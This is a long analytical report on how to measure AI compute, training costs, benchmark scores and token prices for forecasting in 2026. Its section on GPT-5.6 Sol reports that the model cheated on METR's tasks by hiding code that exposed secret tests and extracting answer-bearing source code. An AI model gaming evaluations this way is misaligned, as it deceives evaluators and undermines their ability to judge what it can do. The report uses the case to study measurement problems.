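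Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by that October, which provides a check on Epoch AI's model. The model, built from revenue and press reports, estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Because a Blackwell does the work of about two and a half H100s, the undercount of Blackwells outweighs the overcount of Hoppers. The model's combined total is about 7 percent too low in H100-equivalents, which is very accurate for an estimate from such indirect evidence.

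Google's TPUs have no ordinary market price, because Google designs them and buys them from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025, and calculates the price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For example, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60 percent margin. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50 percent more chips.

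Estimating from partial evidence failed for Amazon's chips. Epoch AI (You et al.) estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that the number was 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the actual number, and even the low end of its range was well above it. Epoch AI had worked from the size of Amazon's data centers and guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. The error hardly affects the world total, since a Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100 and the 1.1 million overcounted chips come to about 4 percent of global capacity. It would matter a great deal for a forecast about Amazon or about Anthropic, its main customer for these chips.

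Amazon's disclosure is also somewhat unclear. Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running, and the figure probably describes February 5 rather than the end of the year. Huawei's output is even less certain. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

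Adding all these chips together as H100-equivalents compares them only by their 8-bit computing power, but running a finished model also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on Epoch AI's index that includes these factors, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world could run would therefore start with too low a growth rate if it used H100-equivalents.

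Finding out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia often discloses what share of its data-center revenue came from "large cloud providers" or from "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to mean those four plus Meta. Anyone who treats the two terms as synonyms will mistake a change in Nvidia's wording for a jump in sales. Those five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

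### How much of it OpenAI uses

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from these figures. Because OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia had been selling, allowing for an installation delay.

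An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so a megawatt powers about 690 of them. A B200 in a GB200 server draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts would have provided 1.3 million H100-equivalents if they had all gone to H100s, or 2.3 million if they had all gone to GB200 servers. The mix that Epoch AI infers gives an estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

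OpenAI didn't say whether it meant IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or the power of the whole facility, including cooling and lights. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90 percent chance, partly because assuming facility power can bring the total down to little more than a million H100-equivalents, which seems too few. The installation delay is also uncertain, and a longer delay means fewer of the chips running at the end of 2025 were Blackwells.

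The figures are also rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt. The rounding error is trivial for 2025 but could be a quarter of the 2023 value. OpenAI's capacity appears to have tripled in 2024, but the rounded figures are compatible with growth of between 2.2 and 4.3 times.

The hardest ambiguity is whether OpenAI's compute includes the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. The 1.9 gigawatt figure probably excludes them, and counting them could raise it by as much as 25 percent. OpenAI can't redirect those machines to research, but it used to receive a fifth of the revenue from them. Since April 2026 it has received none, which weakens the case for counting them.

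As a check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet by dividing its reported cloud computing spending ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025) by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Because the spending totals cover a whole year, estimating the fleet on December 31 requires a guess about how fast spending rose during the year.

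OpenAI's share of the world's compute also depends on how long chips take to install, which is uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 11 percent of 16 million or 14.5 percent of 12 million, which explains the usual range of 10 to 15 percent. That range mostly reflects uncertainty about the delay. Including the uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's own fleet would widen it to something like 8 to 18 percent.

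Epoch AI made similar estimates for four other developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
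| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's figure for its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Company statements about two sites |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because almost all of its chips were in two places that the company has described in detail. Meta's total number of chips is fairly well known, but Meta also uses them to choose posts and advertisements and doesn't disclose the split. Epoch AI calls its own guess "vibe-sy".

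Anthropic's power figure of 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests that the figure is, if anything, too high. The bill may also have been lower because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by using Amazon's and Google's. Two Amazon sites built largely for Anthropic held perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above a million is believable. The table doesn't establish whether Anthropic had more compute than Meta's lab, or whether OpenAI had more than DeepMind.

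### Measuring a data center from above

A company can keep its chips secret, but it's hard to hide the equipment that cools them. Epoch AI looks for data centers in satellite images by their rooftop or ground-level fans, their rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. It then counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat each can remove from its size and number of fans, and calculates

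IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the site's power and the type of chips its owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Permits provide a second measurement. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs a permit that lists the number of generators and their power. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. At a Google site in Omaha, the images showed seven cooling towers, and Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity, expressed in gallons of water per minute.

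Some sites are harder to estimate. Six sources on OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an absurdly high estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single building because Epoch AI had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

The model's predictions fall between 77 and 118 percent of Epoch AI's other estimates, where those exist. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same cases. Epoch AI more cautiously claims that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

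The satellite count can't replace the count of chip sales because it covered only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026 (90 percent interval: 30 to 79 percent). Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. The satellite count is also hard for others to check. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while SemiAnalysis sells access to its own model.

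Which AI data center is the largest depends on what counts as one data center. Epoch AI groups buildings together if they share an owner or operator and are close to each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, but its electrical power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

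### From compute to cost

The simplest way to estimate training cost from known chip-hours is to multiply them by a rental price. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024, with a range of $1.50 to $2.50. At that price, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would have cost $60 million, with a range of $46 million to $77 million.

Meta owned its chips, however. For owned hardware, Cottier and colleagues charge a training run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. They assume that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

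cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Llama's training run used about 30.8 million chip-hours, or 3,520 chip-years. H100 servers sold for about $35,000 per chip, and the network between servers adds 23 percent, for a total of about $43,000 per chip. At a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, hardware loses value at a continuous rate of about 32 percent per year (0.14 × ln 10), so the run cost about $49 million in lost value. Electricity averaged 9 percent of the total cost in Cottier and colleagues' sample, which would bring Llama's cost to about $54 million.

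The result depends on the depreciation assumption. Spreading the price of the chips evenly over six years would put the run's hardware cost at only $25 million. Buying all 16,000 chips would have cost about $700 million.

Estimates of GPT-4's cost vary in the same way, from $40 million for the final training run to $800 million for buying the hardware. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated $78 million using cloud prices. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, but he didn't explain what he was counting. Adding salaries to the $90 million hardware cost of the whole development would easily bring the total above $100 million.

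### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek's next model alarmed investors and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. By then many people were repeating it as the cost of developing the model and comparing it with Altman's $100 million.

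The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3 is another final training run at the same chip rental price. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Both runs performed about 1.2×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, so chip efficiency doesn't explain the difference. V3 was cheaper because it used 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion. It trained on nearly as many tokens as Llama.

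DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Epoch AI notes that Reuters reported a price of about $280,000 for a server with eight H800s, so the servers alone would have cost about $72 million to buy. If final training runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent about $25 million to $45 million on research compute over the period, excluding salaries. This is a guess based on two other companies, but it is closer to the cost people thought they were quoting.

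### The latest values

| Quantity | Value | As of | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | July 2025 | Perhaps a factor of 2 or 3, and larger runs probably exist |
| Largest known data center | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | November 5, 2026 | No published range; typical sites are within 1.4× four times in five |
| AI chips sold | 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | About 1.5× either way for most types of chip, probably less for the total |
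| AI chips operating | 12–16 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Depends on a delay of three to six months |
| Growth in chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | Average since 2023 | No published range; uneven from year to year |

Colossus 2's computing capacity is changing quickly. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 imply that it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and Epoch expected about 1.8 million by early 2027.

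The chip stock is the figure that most needs updating. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of the year, and if the stock tripled again it would reach 60 million. Either figure is a better starting point for a forecast made now than 20 million, as long as the forecaster labels it as a projection.

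A forecast of performance per dollar needs a current level as well as a growth rate, and the level depends on who is buying. According to Epoch AI, Google's sixth-generation TPU v6e provides 3.6×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). Nvidia's GB300, at Epoch AI's estimated price of $38,000 to $49,000, provides 0.8 to 1.1×10^12. Google pays Broadcom a margin on the TPUs it designs, but that margin is lower than the one Nvidia charges its customers. Most of the world's spending on AI chips still goes to Nvidia, so a forecast of what the whole industry can afford should start much closer to the GB300's figure than to the TPU's.

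## Capability levels measured by standard tests

Anyone with access to a model can test it, so capability should be easier to establish than training compute. But a model can have several scores on the same test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a test result as

Y = h_b,v(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's ability, b the test, v its version, p the prompts and harness, r the budget the model may spend, j the method of grading, and ε chance. Forecasters care about θ but can only observe Y, and a change in the harness or the grading can alter Y by as much as a year of progress.

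### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

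| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

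Astra scored 34 points higher on OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Runs usually cost less at higher effort, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. Oddly, "low" effort scored only half as much as "none" on the Standard harness, so a forecaster who had seen only one of those two results would have had a poor idea of the other.

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published the comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still far higher. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3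 benchmark* (2026), about the same two features.

Strands Agents, a software vendor, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 percent with the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The vendor has an interest in promoting its harness.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the other harness gives a better idea of what OpenAI's customers can get from Astra. If forecasters had been asked when a model would first score 95 percent, the correct answer would have been September 2026 with one harness and "not yet" with the other.

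### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Newer tests often use long assignments, so a model's score depends on whether graders give partial credit. A model that gets nine of ten steps right on every assignment scores 90 percent with partial credit and zero without it.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its new GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. That was the partial-credit score, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out. Astra was scored on all 122 tasks, but Fable on only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks in which a fallback model was involved. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is much stricter, because on its main measure one invented citation reduces the score for a whole piece of work to zero.

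Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly in all five of its attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong, to 91 percent, if it has the same chance on every question (0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625). Comparing that 62.5 percent with another model's single-attempt score could therefore understate GPT-6.2 Astra's performance by almost 30 points.

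### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, METR estimates how long it would take.

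A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. The third step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives its equation as

p = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, and σ the same S-shaped curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. The fit chooses h and β to match the model's passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Solving for a success rate of 80 percent gives

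80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model of March 2026, the 50 percent horizon was 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon was a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 produces both. A forecaster who doesn't specify the success rate can therefore be wrong about the starting value by a factor of ten.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually complete these tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people whose times METR uses are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

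A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when it averages 50 percent. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the same model's horizon changes

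In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with a new suite of 228. METR (2026) ran some models on both suites.

| Model | Original suite | New suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
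| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 percent on the new suite, though the model hadn't changed. Older models' values fell and newer ones' rose, so growth since 2023 also looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days on the new suite compared with every 165 days on the original. Costa found that the new suite spreads models' values further apart instead of changing them all by the same factor, so a single conversion factor won't make old values comparable with new ones.

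The estimate of the current growth rate also depends on where the trend line begins. METR's doubling times on the new suite are 196 days since 2019 (using the old suite for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The 55 percent difference for GPT-5 is a small problem compared with that range, since it equals less than three months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days.

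The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon, sometimes in a counterintuitive way. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The standard curve assumes that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

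A few tasks can affect the result just as much. METR has published about 15 percent of its tasks and kept the rest private. Without the public ones, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference from the result on the full set came from a handful of AI research tasks, at which the model seems to have been unusually good. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them.

The human times are also uncertain. METR finds that four out of five of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Its estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length is overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

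One of the original paper's main authors wrote in January that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR (2026)). The published intervals are already wide, and they don't account for errors in task length.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. For example, it hid code in a trial submission that revealed a task's secret tests, and it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its 50 percent horizon in three ways:

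| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimated time horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures how good the model is at finding flaws in METR's software. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

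The largest value is 24 times the smallest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of growth, far more than the difference that changing the suite made for GPT-5.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That seems reasonable, but a forecaster can't use Sol as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR relied on the trend when judging Sol's capability.

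### The ceiling of 2026

METR's January suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. People have completed five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the others are estimates. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve fitted to its results crosses 50 percent at a length where there are hardly any tasks, so the horizon depends mainly on the curve's assumed shape.

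On May 8, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best 80 percent horizon was three hours at the time, still well within the range of the tasks. But that number also depends on the choice of curve, and reasonable alternatives can double it for recent models.

METR also began to rely on other tests. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September used five tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget (METR 2026). On November 20, METR added much longer tasks to its chart and published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

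*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. That suggests a horizon of roughly 40 hours, presumably at 50 percent success. The figure is second-hand, so it needs a wide uncertainty range.

The same update found that models did worse when success was hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

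Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. OpenAI's own records give this some support. Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon and Opus 4.6's slope should complete about 83 percent of three-hour tasks.

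Naam also says that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. This part of the argument is weaker, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give agents as the models improved. If staff hand over harder work every month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. The gap in level is harder to explain away, and it's a good reason not to use METR's horizon as a baseline for how much research AI can do unaided.

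### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests to avoid the ceiling of any single one. It uses the model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a score depends on the difference between an AI system's capability C and a test's difficulty D, multiplied by a slope α. Epoch AI collects scores for many systems on many tests and finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores. An old system and a new one with no test in common can still be compared through a third system that shares tests with each.

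The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D doesn't change the predicted scores, because all the differences stay the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every α doesn't change them either. A zero and a unit therefore have to be chosen, and fixing the values of two systems sets both. In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 has exactly 150. Neither has an uncertainty interval, so these appear to be the fixed points.

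One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later. Ratios of ECI values are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 20-point lead does not mean it is 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The intervals are often wide enough to matter:

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
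| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro's interval is about seven points wide, which equals half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. GPT-4's interval includes 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months later, so these data don't rule out that the two models were equally capable.

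Epoch AI has to re-estimate past values because every new score goes into the same calculation as the old ones. Suppose a new test shows a larger gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 than earlier tests did. The scale fixes that gap at 20 points, so each point comes to represent a larger difference in capability, and the distances between the other models shrink. A model's ECI can therefore change years after it was last tested. To measure growth, a forecaster should take both values from the same edition of the table.

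According to Epoch AI, the best score's growth rate rose by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models, but the two indicators partly reflect the same models, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. OpenAI measures progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index.

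Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, so if the top score rises 14 points a year, the leading model of November 2026 would score about 168.

### Faulty and exhausted tests

Tests contain mistakes. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted programming test, measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 percent of the whole test, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems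 during training, which raises their scores. The two errors shift scores in opposite directions, and readers can't tell from a published score how large each one is.

In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a new version of its mathematics test, FrontierMath, that corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent when it was introduced in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new version of the tier, missing one problem. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original tier had been impossible to answer correctly, a model as good as Astra would still have scored above 50 percent by solving the rest.

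Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. A score near 100 percent gives a forecaster only a lower limit on ability, and the next model can't do visibly better. New tests leave plenty of room for improvement but have no history from which to calculate a growth rate. The research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test with long tasks from 11 fields, in November 2026, and the best model completed 12 percent of the tasks, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports.

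### The best model and the model people use

The most capable model at any time may be one that only its developer can use. In November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Thezvi writes that one could still explain the public models alone by a single jump with no other change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Forecasts of what AI companies can do may therefore need different growth rates, as well as different baselines, from forecasts of what their customers can do.

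Companies also restrict access to some of the models they announce. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second on GDPx with 10.9 percent, but only selected cybersecurity teams had access to it. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra third, at 9.6 percent, although SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered both scores. Astra ranks first without the three fields in which the filters intervened. The result without those fields better reflects what the model can do, but most customers use it with the filters.

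Customers often don't use the highest setting either. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines several tests, but at the next setting down the top models are tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. Cheaper models can also score nearly as well. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

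The model most people use is harder to identify. It can be much less capable than the best one released, as it was for ChatGPT's free users before August 2025.

Even the best released model may not be good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI.

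### Which measure to use

If a forecasting question names a test, the baseline is the best score on that version of the test under the rules in the question. If the question is broader, the forecaster has to choose a measure.

| Measure | Latest value | As of | Most useful for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | How models compare on unfamiliar problems |
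| 50% time horizon | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra), from press reports | November 2026 | The length of software tasks AI can sometimes complete |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours, on the January 2026 suite | May 2026 | The length of software tasks AI can usually complete |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 168, a projection | November 2026 | The overall pace of progress |
| GDPx | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) | November 2, 2026 | Whether AI can do long professional tasks alone |

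ECI is the best choice for a trend over several years, since it has no ceiling and doesn't depend on any one test, but nobody knows what a model with 200 points could do. The time horizon is easier to connect to the real world, at least for software, but its starting value is uncertain by a factor of two or more. For a forecast about jobs or research, tests like GDPx are closer to the subject, but the forecaster will have to guess the growth rate.

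Forecasts that predict capability from training compute are based on very little data. Costa examined 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 systems with publicly downloadable weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all of those from 2026. Of the 71 measurements Costa collected, 52 came from METR's January 2026 suite, so several forecasts that agree with one another may all depend on its 228 tasks.

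## Prices, revenue and research automation as companies report them

Outsiders can test a model or photograph a data center, but they can't read a company's sales records or watch its researchers work. So forecasters mostly depend on what the companies publish about revenue and about how much AI speeds up AI research. Token prices are public, but they don't show how many tokens a customer has to buy.

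### Token prices and task prices

AI companies charge by the token, usually several times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads. To measure how prices change, researchers pick a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a certain test, and find the cheapest model that reached it at each date. This price at fixed capability can fall quickly while the best model gets more expensive. According to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor.

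A customer who wants a finished piece of work cares about a different price:

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

Suppose the token price halves, but the newer model reasons at greater length and uses three times as many tokens.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | −50% |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 600,000 | +200% |
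| Cost per attempt | $2.00 | $3.00 | +50% |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | |
| Cost per completed task | $4.00 | $3.33 | −17% |
| The same, with $10 of human checking per attempt | $24.00 | $14.44 | −40% |

The price has fallen by half, risen by half or fallen by a sixth, depending on what the customer is paying for. When a person has to check the work, nearly all of the saving comes from the success rate, and the token price hardly matters.

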